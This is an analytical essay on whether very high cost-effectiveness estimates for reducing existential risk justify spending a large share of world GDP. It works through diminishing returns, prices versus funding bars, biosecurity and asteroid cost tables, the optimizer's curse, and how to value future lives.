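# Whether extreme cost-effectiveness estimates for existential risk imply spending a large share of the economy on it

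## The argument and the terms it uses

Existential risk is the chance of an event that causes human extinction or permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. Philosophers, economists and a few charitable foundations have tried to estimate how much good a dollar spent on lowering that chance does, and some of their estimates are enormous because the future could contain so many people. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney 2023) gives ten quadrillion as a typical lower-end estimate of the expected number of future lives. On that figure, an action that lowers the chance of extinction by one part in ten thousand saves a trillion lives in expectation (averaged over possible outcomes). Antimalarial bednets, which *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) takes as roughly the most good that money can do in the near term, save a life for about $4,000.

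People disagree widely about how many times more good a dollar does when spent on reducing existential risk than on the best near-term alternative. Greaves and Tarsney have the impression that some longtermists (people who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, largely because so many people may live in it) put the ratio at ten to one or lower, while others put it at 10,000 to one or higher. Much larger figures are easy to produce. In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective*, Grilo (2024) multiplies a tiny reduction in risk per dollar by an expected future of more than 10^52 lives and gets about 3 × 10^39 lives saved per dollar. Grilo once accepted this kind of conclusion but now disputes it.

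The world economy produces roughly $100 trillion a year. If a cost-effectiveness estimate of 10,000 to one is anywhere near right, it seems to justify spending a tenth of that output, or even half, on reducing existential risk. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, call this problem overshoot: an argument meant to show that humanity should do more about nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters also implies that it should accept extreme costs today for minuscule reductions in risk. Greaves and Tarsney expect some people to treat a recommendation to spend, say, 80% of world GDP as a reductio ad absurdum, a conclusion so hard to believe that some step in the reasoning must be wrong. To find the faulty step, if there is one, we need to set out the argument step by step.

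### The premises and the replies to them

In full, the inference runs like this:

1. At today's level of spending, one more dollar for existential risk reduction does an enormous amount of good.
2. The dollars after it, into the trillions, do good at about the same rate.
3. No other use of those dollars does as much good.
4. Therefore the world would do best to put an enormous share of its income into reducing existential risk.

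Premise 1 is about a single dollar and the conclusion is about trillions, so the argument depends mainly on premise 2, which people who draw the conclusion rarely state. Greaves and Tarsney point out that the standard case for longtermism rests on estimates at or near the current level of spending and leaves open how fast the good per dollar would fall as spending rose. They note that someone can accept that case and still think that, once the world spent 2% of GDP on well-chosen projects, further money would do as much good spent on the near term as on the long term. The usual reply to the puzzle is that returns diminish, which denies premise 2. Shulman and Thornley expect them to diminish steeply. But the reply alone doesn't establish how fast returns fall, and if they fall slowly from a very high starting point, a very large budget can still be worth spending.

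Other critics dispute premise 1. titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high*, points to a statistical problem known as the optimizer's curse. When someone makes rough estimates for many threats and picks the largest, that estimate is likely to be too high, and the rougher the estimates, the greater the exaggeration. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects more broadly to one kind of input, forecasts of human extinction from AI. If those forecasts are as poor as the essay maintains, a government has no reliable figure to put into premise 1.

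Premise 3 compares risk reduction with other uses of the money, so it fails if one of them is better. Extinction looks uniquely bad in the long run partly because people assume that humanity would recover from anything less. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, observe that recovery depends on how many children the survivors choose to have, so a catastrophe that most of humanity survives might still leave the population lower for a very long time. Preventing smaller disasters could then rival preventing extinction as a use of the money. The premise can also fail without any single strong rival. The first dollars for risk reduction might come out of spending on luxuries, but the trillionth would come out of spending on food and medicine, so the premise could be true now and become false as spending on risk reduction grows.

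One can also accept the whole argument, including its conclusion, and deny that anyone must act on it. The conclusion is about what would be best, and Greaves and Tarsney stress that this is separate from what people are obliged to do. Most people who think it would do more good to give 99% of their income to the world's poorest do not think they have a duty to do so. Greaves and Tarsney add that this distinction makes the conclusion only somewhat easier to accept. If the best budget were vast, it would be odd to conclude that nobody had any reason to move towards it.

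These replies have different implications for donors. A donor whom titotal persuades has a reason to give less to existential risk this year. Someone persuaded only that returns diminish can keep giving, because the next dollar may still do more good there than anywhere else, until other people's money has used up the good opportunities.

### The terms

The word "permanently" in the definition of existential risk excludes catastrophes from which humanity could recover. MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, quotes the definition from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*: an existential catastrophe is "the destruction of humanity’s longterm potential", whether through extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a dystopia with no way out. Excluding recoverable catastrophes makes a large difference to the estimates.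 Shulman and Thornley report that Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 5%, and the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at one in a thousand.

Ord estimates the total existential risk over the same hundred years at about one in six. The largest parts of it are AI whose goals conflict with human ones, at one in ten, and engineered pandemics, at one in thirty. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he calls the numbers "my own subjective estimates" and says he published them because he thought it almost irresponsible to write a whole book on the subject and call the risks merely "serious". The one in six already allows for humanity recognising the danger and acting on it; if people carry on mostly ignoring the risks, his guess is one in three. In *The Precipice Revisited*,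 a talk from February 2024, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had gone down and the risk from nuclear weapons up, with no clear direction for pandemics or AI, and that none of his rounded figures had moved far.

The book warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, which would put the total anywhere from about 6% to 50%. MichaelA finds even that range surprisingly confident for such a subject, and notes that an estimate that is already high could be a hundred times too high but not a hundred times too low. One in six is still useful in calculations, provided nobody mistakes it for a measurement. We also can't infer from it how much reducing the risk would cost, because a large risk can cost less to reduce than a small one.

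Small changes in risk are usually measured in basis points. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point (0.01%), so a mortgage rate that goes from 5% to 6% has risen by 100 basis points. Ord's figure of one in six is about 1,667 basis points, and no budget can reduce a risk of that size by more than that. Using basis points also avoids ambiguity, because "cutting existential risk by 1%" might mean lowering Ord's figure by a hundredth of its value, which is about 17 basis points, or by a full percentage point, which is 100.

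Marginal cost-effectiveness is the good that the next dollar does, whereas average cost-effectiveness is the total good done divided by total spending. In reducing risk, the next unit usually costs more than the earlier ones did. Suppose a field has spent $1 billion and removed ten basis points of risk. The average cost is $100 million per basis point, but this doesn't determine the cost of the eleventh, which could be $100 million or $10 billion. The returns curve plots total risk removed against total spending. At the current level of spending, average cost-effectiveness is the curve's height divided by the amount spent, and marginal cost-effectiveness is its slope.

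Returns diminish when that slope gets flatter, so that each further dollar removes less risk than the one before. The first smoke alarm in a house gives the people asleep in it a lot of protection, and the sixth adds very little. The sixth still removes some risk, and whether to buy it depends on what else the household could do with the money.

Willingness to pay is the most that a person or society would give up for a stated reduction in risk, and the price is what that reduction costs. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, illustrates the difference with headphones. Good ones were worth at least $6,000 to him in concentration and peace of mind, and he would have paid that if he had no alternative, but excellent ones sell for under $500. Someone who mistook the $6,000 for the price would overpay badly. NunoSempere suspects that the same confusion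 has inflated the value people see in longtermist projects. The mistake is easy to make because published figures per basis point of risk reduction range from a few million dollars to tens of billions, and some are prices while others are valuations. The terms add to the confusion, since NunoSempere himself uses "willingness to pay" for what a donor should be ready to spend given the cheaper options available. That is closer to a funding bar, the highest price per unit of risk reduction that a funder will accept.

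Governments measure willingness to pay with the value of a statistical life, the sum they assign to preventing one expected death. They derive it from how people trade money against small risks, such as what they spend on bicycle helmets and smoke alarms or how much extra pay they want for risky work. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to escape a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. The U.S. Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, according to Shulman and Thornley. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk*, Jones (2025) starts from $10 million a life and finds that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year's average income. Economic models use this reasoning to justify spending whole percentage points of GDP. The calculation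 doesn't show whether a reduction of that size can be bought at that price.

### Who is asking

How much we should spend depends on who "we" are. A donor has a fixed sum, usually small relative to the problem, and wants to know where the next dollar does the most good. The donor needs to know the alternatives, but hardly needs to know how returns change as total spending grows, because one foundation's giving barely changes that total. NunoSempere distinguishes two decisions. Someone choosing between existential risk and global health has to compare the cost of reducing existential risk by one basis point with the roughly $5,000 it takes to save a life through the best health charities. Someone who has already settled on existential risk can ignore the value of survival, since it multiplies every option equally, and look for the cheapest way to reduce the risk by a basis point.

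A government spends other people's money and answers to voters. It ordinarily tests a programme by asking whether the benefits to its citizens, measured by their own willingness to pay, exceed the cost. Shulman and Thornley think this test already justifies spending much more on catastrophes than governments now do. They also warn advocates against calculating a project's cost-effectiveness with all future generations counted and then comparing the result with a threshold that officials designed for benefits to the living. A government that funded every project that met the threshold this way would soon spend more than most of its citizens would accept.

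The third asker is an imaginary planner who controls the entire world product and faces no election. The planner has nobody else's money to draw on, so every dollar for risk reduction comes out of something else the planner cares about. Whether to spend a tenth or a half of the economy is properly a question for this planner. Greaves and Tarsney in effect pose it when they imagine giving more and more resources to people who will spend them as well as possible for the far future, and ask at what point, if ever, this stops being better than near-term spending. The planner's optimal budget is the one at which the last dollar's benefit equals its cost. Finding it starts with the donor's ratio of 10,000 to one, but also requires the whole returns curve and an account of what the rest of the economy loses at each step.

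Whether a given cost per life saved is good value depends on who is spending the money. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten) compares the $10 million that Jones uses as the value of an American life with the $5,000 or so it costs charities to save a life in poor countries, a difference of about 2,000 times. A project that saves a life for $1 million is therefore good value for the U.S. government but a poor choice for a donor who is free to fund health work abroad. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* counts only the benefit to people already alive and estimates that reducing existential risk costs around $10,000 per year of life. That compares badly with the best global health programmes but well with what rich countries pay for extra healthcare.

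The planner's figures also apply poorly to other funders' decisions. NunoSempere supposes that humanity, facing an asteroid on a certain collision course, might devote its entire output to deflecting it for ten years, about $1,000 trillion in all. A civilisation with no other way to survive could reasonably pay that much. But the figure tells a foundation with $10 billion very little about whether to fund a particular laboratory, because cheaper options could use far more money than the foundation has.

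## How the cost of reducing existential risk is estimated

An estimate of the price per basis point needs four inputs. The first is the baseline risk, the chance of catastrophe over some period if nobody runs the programme. The others are the share of that risk the programme would remove if it worked, the chance that it works, and what it costs. The price is then:

price per basis point = cost ÷ (baseline risk in basis points × share removed × chance of success)

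Suppose a hypothetical programme costs $2 billion and addresses a threat with a 3% chance, or 300 basis points, of ending humanity this century. If the programme has a one-in-five chance of working, and would remove a tenth of the risk if it did, the expected reduction is 300 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 6 basis points. The cost is therefore about $333 million per basis point, a figure that doesn't depend on the value placed on survival.

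### Pandemics and asteroids

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimate the cost of bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards. The World Bank had estimated that this would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years and prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extend the programme to a century, allowing for cheaper maintenance and occasional upgrades, and estimate a total cost of about $250 billion. They assume that it would reduce existential risk by only 1%, because anyone trying to kill everybody would design the disease to defeat medical defences. The reduction is 1% of the existing risk, and this figure combines the share of the risk the programme would remove if it succeeded with its chance of succeeding.

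The first of three estimates of the baseline risk comes from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford. The median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would.

The second estimate starts from a risk assessment of experiments that make viruses more dangerous, which put the yearly chance that an accident in the United States would start a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double this to allow for deliberate misuse and multiply it by four to cover the rest of the world. They assume that one in 10,000 such pandemics would be an existential catastrophe, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

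The third extrapolates from past wars and terrorist attacks. Their death tolls follow a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by a constant factor. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extend this pattern to events that kill more than five billion people and assume that a tenth of such events would lead to extinction.

On the survey's 2%, the baseline is 200 basis points. The programme removes 1% of that, or 2 basis points, at $125 billion each. The other baselines give much higher prices:

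| Baseline | Risk per century (basis points) | Amount removed (basis points) | Price per basis point | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, engineered pandemic | 200 | 2 | $125 billion | $0.125 |
| Survey, natural pandemic | 5 | 0.05 | $5 trillion | $5 |
| Dangerous research, high | 0.8 | 0.008 | $31 trillion | $31 |
| Dangerous research, low | 0.016 | 0.00016 | $1,600 trillion | $1,600 |
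| Power law, high | 1.4 | 0.014 | $18 trillion | $18 |
| Power law, low | 0.5 | 0.005 | $50 trillion | $50 |

Where the whole risk is below one basis point, the price is only a rate, since there isn't a full basis point to buy.

The last column gives the cost per life-year that Millett and Snyder-Beattie publish. They calculate it as C/(N × L × R), where C is the cost, N the number of catastrophes expected in a century, L the life-years lost in each and R the share of the risk removed. For extinction they set L at 10^16 life-years, roughly the number a population of ten billion would live over 1.6 million years. Reducing extinction risk by one basis point saves an expected trillion life-years, so the programme's extremely high price of $5 trillion per basis point is equivalent to a very low price of $5 per life-year.

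These costs are high partly because the calculation charges the full $250 billion to extinction risk, although the same health systems would also prevent ordinary pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also expect that far cheaper options exist, and mention the three-person office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, which costs less than $1 million a year. But they have no data behind the 1% relative reduction in risk, and if the true figure were 0.1%, every cost in the table would be ten times higher. The baseline risk matters just as much. Using Ord's estimate of one in thirty for engineered pandemics would lower the cost to $75 billion per basis point. A reader who mistook the 1% for a full percentage point would get $2.5 billion per basis point whatever the baseline.

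The cost of reducing risk should be easier to estimate for asteroids than for nuclear war, because scientists can estimate how many large asteroids pass near the Earth and track how many they have found (Open Philanthropy, *Asteroid detection*, 2013). Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) used asteroids as the example for an early cost estimate, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie report as about $2.50 per life-year. If the future contains 1.6 × 10^16 life-years, that is $4 trillion per basis point of risk reduction.

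Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, revised the calculation for the surveys astronomers have carried out since the mid-1990s, which cost about $600 million. The chance that an asteroid at least 10 km across hits the Earth in an average century is about 1 in 1.5 million. Newberry assumes that such an impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction and that early detection would give humanity a 5% chance of averting the harm. Together, these figures imply a one in three billion chance that the surveys save humanity, or a cost of $180 trillion per basis point of reduction in extinction risk. If humanity stays on Earth, with about 10^14 lives to come, the surveys cost $18,000 per life saved. If humanity spreads through the Solar System, each dollar saves about 500 million lives.

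Even here, where astronomers have measured the baseline, the other inputs are largely guesses. Newberry describes the 5% as a placeholder, since nobody has ever averted an impact. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* follows Matheny in assuming 50% for a programme that also tests deflection. Newberry then estimates that tracking the remaining asteroids would cost $1.2 billion and eliminate most of a remaining extinction risk of 1 in 150 million. That comes to $18 trillion per basis point, a tenth of the figure for the work already done, although the last part of a search would usually cost more for the same reduction in risk. The figure is lower because this second calculation treats 1 in 150 million as the chance of extinction and assumes that the work removes nearly all of it, so it uses neither the 1% nor the 5%. Including them would make the cost per basis point 2,000 times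 higher.

### Prices, funding bars and valuations

Many of the figures that donors quote aren't based on calculations like these. NunoSempere wrote a paper for the charity evaluator SoGive and posted it some years later, in July 2026. In it, he separates three questions that a dollar figure per basis point might answer.

Estimates of the cost of reducing existential risk can refer to three different figures. The first is the value of survival, calculated by multiplying the number of people who would live by a high value for each, such as $50,000 to $100,000 per year of life. The second is the most a donor could pay before global health became a better use of the money. This calculation uses the same number of people but only about $5,000 per life. The third is the amount a donor would actually have to spend to reduce the risk. It depends almost entirely on information about specific programmes,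 which the first two figures don't require.

The Effective Altruism Forum is a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. In 2021, the researcher Linchuan Zhang asked there how much the movement should be willing to spend to reduce existential risk by a basis point, but different people answered different questions. Zhang's own answer was $100 million to $1 billion, which NunoSempere says rested on a gut feeling about the grants available. Zhang was comfortable funding a project that dependably removed a basis point for $100 million, and leaned towards accepting $300 million if the project couldn't wait. At $1 billion, Zhang leaned against funding the project but favoured research into it, partly because more money might arrive later.

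Another participant multiplied seven billion living people by $5,000 and took 0.01% of the result, which gave $3.5 billion per basis point. NunoSempere, who also counted future people but discounted them at 5% a year, got $70 billion. Someone else assumed that grants for the long-term future do 10 to 100 times as much good as grants for global health and derived a range of $34 million to $340 million, but warned that this was the wrong way to do it. One participant started at $50 million, then halved it after asking whether a single basis point would be worth taking that much away from existing organisations. Several answers were within a factor of ten of one another, but that is weak evidence about the price, because none of the participants had measured it.

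A higher figure, $200 trillion per world saved, comes from *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (Wiblin and Harris 2021), an interview with Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. This is $20 billion per basis point. Cotra was estimating the value of the foundation's "last dollar". A foundation that plans to spend its whole endowment should reject a grant today if the last dollar it will ever spend would do more good. Cotra wanted to know whether the part of the foundation concerned with the long-term future could spend the whole endowment well. The estimate was for research to speed up the response to new pathogens, an area that seemed dependable and able to absorb a great deal of money.

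Cotra considered the $20 billion figure conservative and thought that work on AI risk did more good per dollar. The figure was therefore a minimum estimate of what long-term spending could achieve, which the foundation wanted to compare with near-term giving.

Rethink Priorities, a research group, released a model in 2023 for comparing projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. According to NunoSempere, its default settings include a project that costs $8 billion to $20 billion and reduces existential risk by 0.6%, with some chance of making things worse. He converts this to between $1.6 million and $4 million per basis point, but the arithmetic is wrong. If 0.6% means 0.6 percentage points, the project removes 60 basis points at $133 million to $333 million each. The cost may be higher, because Rethink Priorities measures a project's effect as a proportional cut in the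 yearly risk. Applied to Ord's one-in-six estimate, a 0.6% proportional cut removes only 10 basis points, at $800 million to $2 billion each. The default settings are examples that users can replace, not findings about a real project.

Zhang's bar shows how easily a figure can change its meaning. NunoSempere mentions an unpublished document by Thomas Kwa that works backwards from Zhang's answer to put prices on other things the movement might buy. In a later forum debate about whether the case for reducing existential risk depends on future people, the bar was converted into a cost per life. A basis point of risk to eight billion people is 800,000 deaths in expectation, so $100 million to $1 billion per basis point is $125 to $1,250 per life saved. Those figures were then compared with the $4,500 it takes to save a life with bednets, as if both had been estimated from programmes.

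A critic in that debate objected that setting a bar doesn't show whether any projects meet it. For example, proposing that charity evaluators recommend only charities that save a life for $500 would not show that such charities exist. Zhang had already worried that too many later decisions would rest on a rough guess.

A well-informed funder's bar does carry some information about prices, so the confusion is understandable. A funder who could rank every project by price would start with the cheapest and continue until the money ran out, setting the bar at the price of the last project funded. But Zhang had no such list, and a bar also rises when the funder gets richer, even if project prices stay the same.

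### A price from the AI safety field

NunoSempere did attempt to work out a price from work that people have actually done. He takes the whole community of AI safety researchers, estimates what it has cost so far and divides by the risk it has removed. His inputs are:

- existential risk removed: 0.01% to 2%, or 1 to 200 basis points
- number of people: 300 to 10,000
- cost per person: $70,000 to $150,000 a year
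- average career so far: three to seven years

The most favourable combination is 300 people at $70,000 a year for three years, which costs $63 million for a reduction of 200 basis points, or about $315,000 per basis point. The least favourable costs $10.5 billion for one basis point. NunoSempere's published range, $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, is narrower because he treats each input as a spread of possible values, and all four are rarely at their most favourable or least favourable values at once.

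The median price is $26.7 million per basis point, but the mean is $93.8 billion, about 3,500 times higher. The mean is so high because in a few of the possible cases the researchers removed almost no risk, and dividing by a number close to zero gives an enormous price. Averaging the basis points bought per million dollars instead gives 0.136, which is equivalent to about $7 million per basis point. This second average is the relevant one for a donor who wants to know how much risk a fixed sum will remove in expectation.

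The most important input, how much existential risk the community has removed, is also the least well supported. NunoSempere set the upper limit at 2% because he was confident that the true figure was below 5% and thought 2% reasonable. SoGive suspected that the figure could be higher and the community smaller, which would lower the estimated cost, but also that each person could cost more. The estimate is also an average for the field, whereas a donor needs to know what one more researcher would add. NunoSempere responds that MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, selects and mentors people well enough to do at least as well as the average.

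A harder problem is that the community may have done harm. He notes that people close to it helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that warnings about powerful AI may have encouraged others to build it. His estimate counts only the benefits. If the harm outweighed them, the money increased risk overall, and the cost of reducing risk can't be calculated from it. He still uses the estimate as a practical benchmark. It falls between about $5.4 million, below which he would fund eagerly, and about $3 billion, above which he would refuse.

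### How wrong the estimates could be

Nobody can test such a price with a trial, because that would take many copies of the world, some with the programme and some without. NunoSempere suggests looking at intermediate results instead. For example, a fellowship could compare the applicants it only just accepted with those it only just rejected, and see which group later did more useful research. This might show that the fellowship produces researchers, but someone would still have to guess how much risk a researcher removes. Estimates can also count the same reduction in risk several times, for instance if a law needed a researcher, a lobbyist and a minister, and the funder of each claims the whole reduction.

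Errors in the inputs also multiply. If each of the four is wrong by a factor of three and all the errors favour the programme, the price is wrong by a factor of 81. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error is about a factor of nine. But an analyst who is too hopeful about the share of risk a programme would remove is probably also too hopeful about its chance of success. Rethink Priorities treats the inputs to its model as independent and warns that links between them could reverse its results. Its calculations also include the value of the future, which varies even more than the price. With 150,000 simulated outcomes, a project's estimated value can change from positive to negative between runs, and it stabilises only with billions of outcomes.

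Picking the project that looks best leads to the optimizer's curse that titotal describes, even when the individual estimates are unbiased. Suppose ten projects all truly cost $1 billion per basis point, and an evaluator's estimates are typically off by a factor of about three in either direction. The best-looking project will usually seem about six times better than it is, at $170 million per basis point. If the typical error is a factor of ten, it will seem to cost about $29 million per basis point, or about $3 million if there are a hundred projects to choose from.

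The standard correction pulls each estimate towards what is typical for projects of its kind. It works in orders of magnitude, so that a factor of 1,000 counts as three:

corrected gap from typical = estimated gap × s² ÷ (s² + e²)

Here s is how much true prices vary between projects and e is the size of the typical error. Suppose projects usually cost about $1 billion per basis point, true prices vary by a factor of about three (s = 0.5), and estimates are off by a factor of ten (e = 1). The fraction is then 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.2. A project with an estimated price of $1 million per basis point looks three orders of magnitude better than typical. After the correction it is 0.6 orders of magnitude better, a factor of four, so the evaluator should expect to pay about $250 million per basis point.

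Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this kind of shrinking in a 2011 essay, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. Extraordinary bargains are rare and mistakes in rough calculations are common, so a rough calculation that shows an extraordinary bargain is more likely to contain a mistake. In one version of his argument, the error grows in proportion to the estimate. If true values follow a bell curve centred on zero with a spread of one, an estimate of x then shrinks to x ÷ (1 + x²), so raising the estimate above 1 lowers the expected true value. An estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, 10 becomes about 0.1, and 1,000 becomes 0.001.

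That result depends on the bell curve, which makes very good projects almost impossible. If a few projects are vastly better than the rest, the correction shrinks high estimates much less. In the example above, letting true prices vary by a factor of 100 (s = 2) raises the fraction to 0.8 and gives a corrected price of about $4 million. Millett and Snyder-Beattie give smallpox eradication as a real example of such a project. It cost roughly $1.5 billion in 2017 dollars and probably saved millions of lives, for hundreds of dollars or less per life. The correction is only as good as the evaluator's estimate of how much projects differ, and hardly anyone has a record of past successes in preventing extinction to base that estimate on.

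Uncertainty can also strengthen the case for action. Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that when a risk looks extremely small, doubt about the calculation should usually raise the estimate, because the true risk has far more room to be higher than lower. If a calculation puts the risk at one in a billion but has a 1% chance of being badly mistaken, the overall risk depends almost entirely on how large the risk is if the calculation is mistaken. A higher baseline risk means a lower cost per basis point of reduction. This effect is largest for the tiny risks in the lower rows of the biosecurity table and much smaller for Ord's one in ten estimate for AI, which has less room to rise.

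The result also depends on which number the evaluator shrinks. Among projects to reduce existential risk, $100 million per basis point is an unremarkable estimate, and a sceptic might only triple it. But if the future holds 10^16 life-years, that price means saving 10,000 life-years per dollar, far more than any other charity. Someone who compares that figure with the record of ordinary charities will shrink it almost to nothing. Defenders of the large estimates can reply that the size of the future multiplies the value of every such project equally, so it gives no reason to doubt the price. The sceptic can answer that the size of the future is itself a rough estimate and needs shrinking too. An evaluator who corrects only the price, to $250 million per basis point, will still conclude that a dollar buys 4,000 life-years.

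## What survival is worth in money

Any estimate of life-years saved per dollar depends on how many people will ever live. To compare risk reduction with other spending, we need to convert assumptions about that number into a monetary value. The value of survival, V, is how much it would be worth to avoid an existential catastrophe for certain, so reducing the risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) is worth V ÷ 10,000. Estimates of V differ mainly because people disagree about how many lives are at stake, and much less because they disagree about the value of each life.

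### People alive now

The simplest estimate counts only the eight billion people now alive. If each life is valued at $5,000, which is what it costs to save one through the best charities, V is $40 trillion and a basis point of risk reduction is worth $4 billion. If each is valued at $1 million, still well below what U.S. agencies use, V is $8,000 trillion and a basis point is worth $800 billion.

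The $8,000 trillion total equals 80 years of world product, so nobody could pay it. Like any figure based on what people pay to avoid small risks, it makes sense only when multiplied by a small risk. Reducing everyone's chance of dying by one basis point (one in 10,000) is worth $800 billion, or $100 per person.

Counting years of life gives a similar result. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* starts from 7.6 billion people with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If they all died tomorrow, they would lose 32.5 years each, or 247 billion life-years. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) uses $100 per life-year as a benchmark for the best health charities, which would make V about $25 trillion. This is less than $40 trillion because bednets mostly save young children, who have more years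 ahead than the average person.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for somebody, so nobody loses anything by never being born. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* supposes a 1% chance of extinction this century, spread evenly over the years, and a programme that removes a hundredth of that risk for $1 billion a year. Each year's spending then saves about 250,000 expected life-years at $4,000 each. The essay's own average is $9,200 because it averages the cost over a range of values for the inputs.

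The result also depends on which people the view includes. If only those alive today count, the same programme is worth less in ten years, because some of them will have died. If the view includes whoever is alive when disaster strikes, a bomb set to go off in a thousand years still counts as harmful. Carl Shulman, commenting on the essay, pointed out that almost anything we do now changes who is later conceived, so this second version has to take into account how many people there are, whoever they turn out to be. Another common version gives no weight to happy future lives but counts miserable ones as bad, so V could be negative.

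### Adding future people

V becomes much larger if creating a happy life is as good as saving one. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), supposes that a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, which would make 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Greaves and MacAskill give three estimates of the number of future lives. The most restricted, 10^14, is for ten billion people living on Earth for a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts. Their low estimate is 10^18 and their main estimate is 10^24.

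| Who counts | Lives | V at $5,000 a life | Value of a basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 × 10^9 | $4 × 10^13 | $4 billion |
| Earth for a million years | 10^14 | $5 × 10^17 | $50 trillion |
| Earth for a billion years | 10^16 | $5 × 10^19 | $5,000 trillion |
| Low estimate with space settlement | 10^18 | $5 × 10^21 | $5 × 10^17 |
| Main estimate | 10^24 | $5 × 10^27 | $5 × 10^23 |

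Reducing the risk by one basis point is worth half a year of world output on the million-year estimate and five billion years of it on the main estimate. These calculations also apply the $5,000 figure where it doesn't hold. It is the cost of saving the next life, and no charity could save 10^14 people at that price, because there are not that many people to save.

The main estimate is so high because it is an average over possible futures, and a small chance of a huge population outweighs everything else. A 50% chance that nobody lives after us only halves the average, while a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years makes the million-year estimate a hundred times larger. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that a one in 10,000 chance of settling the Milky Way adds 10^32 lives to the average. A one in a billion chance of settling the Solar System is enough to produce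 their low estimate of 10^18 lives.

Numbers this large hardly constrain a decision. Bostrom's highest estimate of future lives is 10^52, most of them digital minds. He gives this estimate a 1% chance of being right and calculates that reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 10^20 lives. The correct answer is 10^30, ten billion times more, but the error makes no difference to his argument.

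Grilo's 3 × 10^39 lives per dollar comes from a similar multiplication. In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective*, he takes the median of the funding bars he had collected, equivalent to about $460 million per basis point. At that rate, a dollar lowers the chance of extinction by about 2 × 10^-13. He then supposes the future could hold anywhere from 10^23 to 10^54 lives, with each order of magnitude equally likely, which gives an average of 1.4 × 10^52.

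Grilo rejects the answer because preventing extinction in the next few decades may do almost nothing to make the largest futures more likely. A pen that disappears from a desk is probably somewhere in the house, and very unlikely to be on Mars. Similarly, he expects that a world that escapes extinction will most probably end up only a little better than one that doesn't. In the extreme case, the last human dies in 2050 instead of 2049. Many outcomes lie between that and a settled galaxy, and if the extra probability falls exponentially as the outcomes get better, the largest ones add practically nothing to the expected value of preventing extinction.

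Fin Moorhouse replied with the example of a healthy 22-year-old stranded on an island, whose only way home is a dangerous week on a raft. Surviving that week restores almost a whole lifetime. Owen Cotton-Barratt similarly argued that averting a death greatly increases life expectancy unless the person would die of something else moments later. Moorhouse conceded that a rescue can do lasting harm, and that the measures needed to prevent extinction might rule out the best futures. Still, both replies show that Grilo's conclusion depends on which dangers remain after the first has passed, not just on the general rule that effects fade with distance.

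### Discount rates and the chance of dying out

A discount rate can allow for the chance that future people never live, and for the view that their lives count for less. Suppose N people are alive every year, a year of life is worth x dollars, and each year counts for a fraction d less than the year before. Then:

V = N × x × (1 + (1 − d) + (1 − d)² + …) = N × x ÷ d

At a discount rate of 5%, the entire future is worth 20 years like the present one. At 0.01% it is worth 10,000.

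NunoSempere's answer of $70 billion to Zhang's forum question comes from this formula, with seven billion people, $5,000 per year of life and a 5% discount rate. With ten billion people, $10,000 and 3%, a basis point is worth $333 billion. He thought a planner for the whole world should use a rate close to zero, and lowering the 3% to 0.01% raises the value to $100 trillion, about 1,400 times the first figure. The drop in the discount rate from 5% to 0.01% accounts for a factor of 500, and the other two inputs together for less than three. All these figures put a high price on a year of life. At $100 a year, the $70 billion would be $1.4 billion.

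Nearly everyone accepts discounting future welfare for the chance that extinction will prevent it. Many philosophers find it hard to defend discounting welfare simply because it lies in the future. If extinction risk is the only reason to discount, the discount rate d equals the yearly risk of extinction, r, and humanity can expect to last 1/r years.

The same cut in yearly risk therefore adds more years to the expected future when the risk is already lower. Halving a yearly risk of 0.2% lengthens the expected future from 500 years to 1,000, and halving it again lengthens it to 2,000. Cutting the risk from 0.15% to 0.1% adds 333 years, while cutting it by the same amount again, to 0.05%, adds 1,000. Each halving could cost twice as much as the last and still add as many years per dollar. This works against diminishing returns, because a dollar that removes less risk than the one before may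 still do more good.

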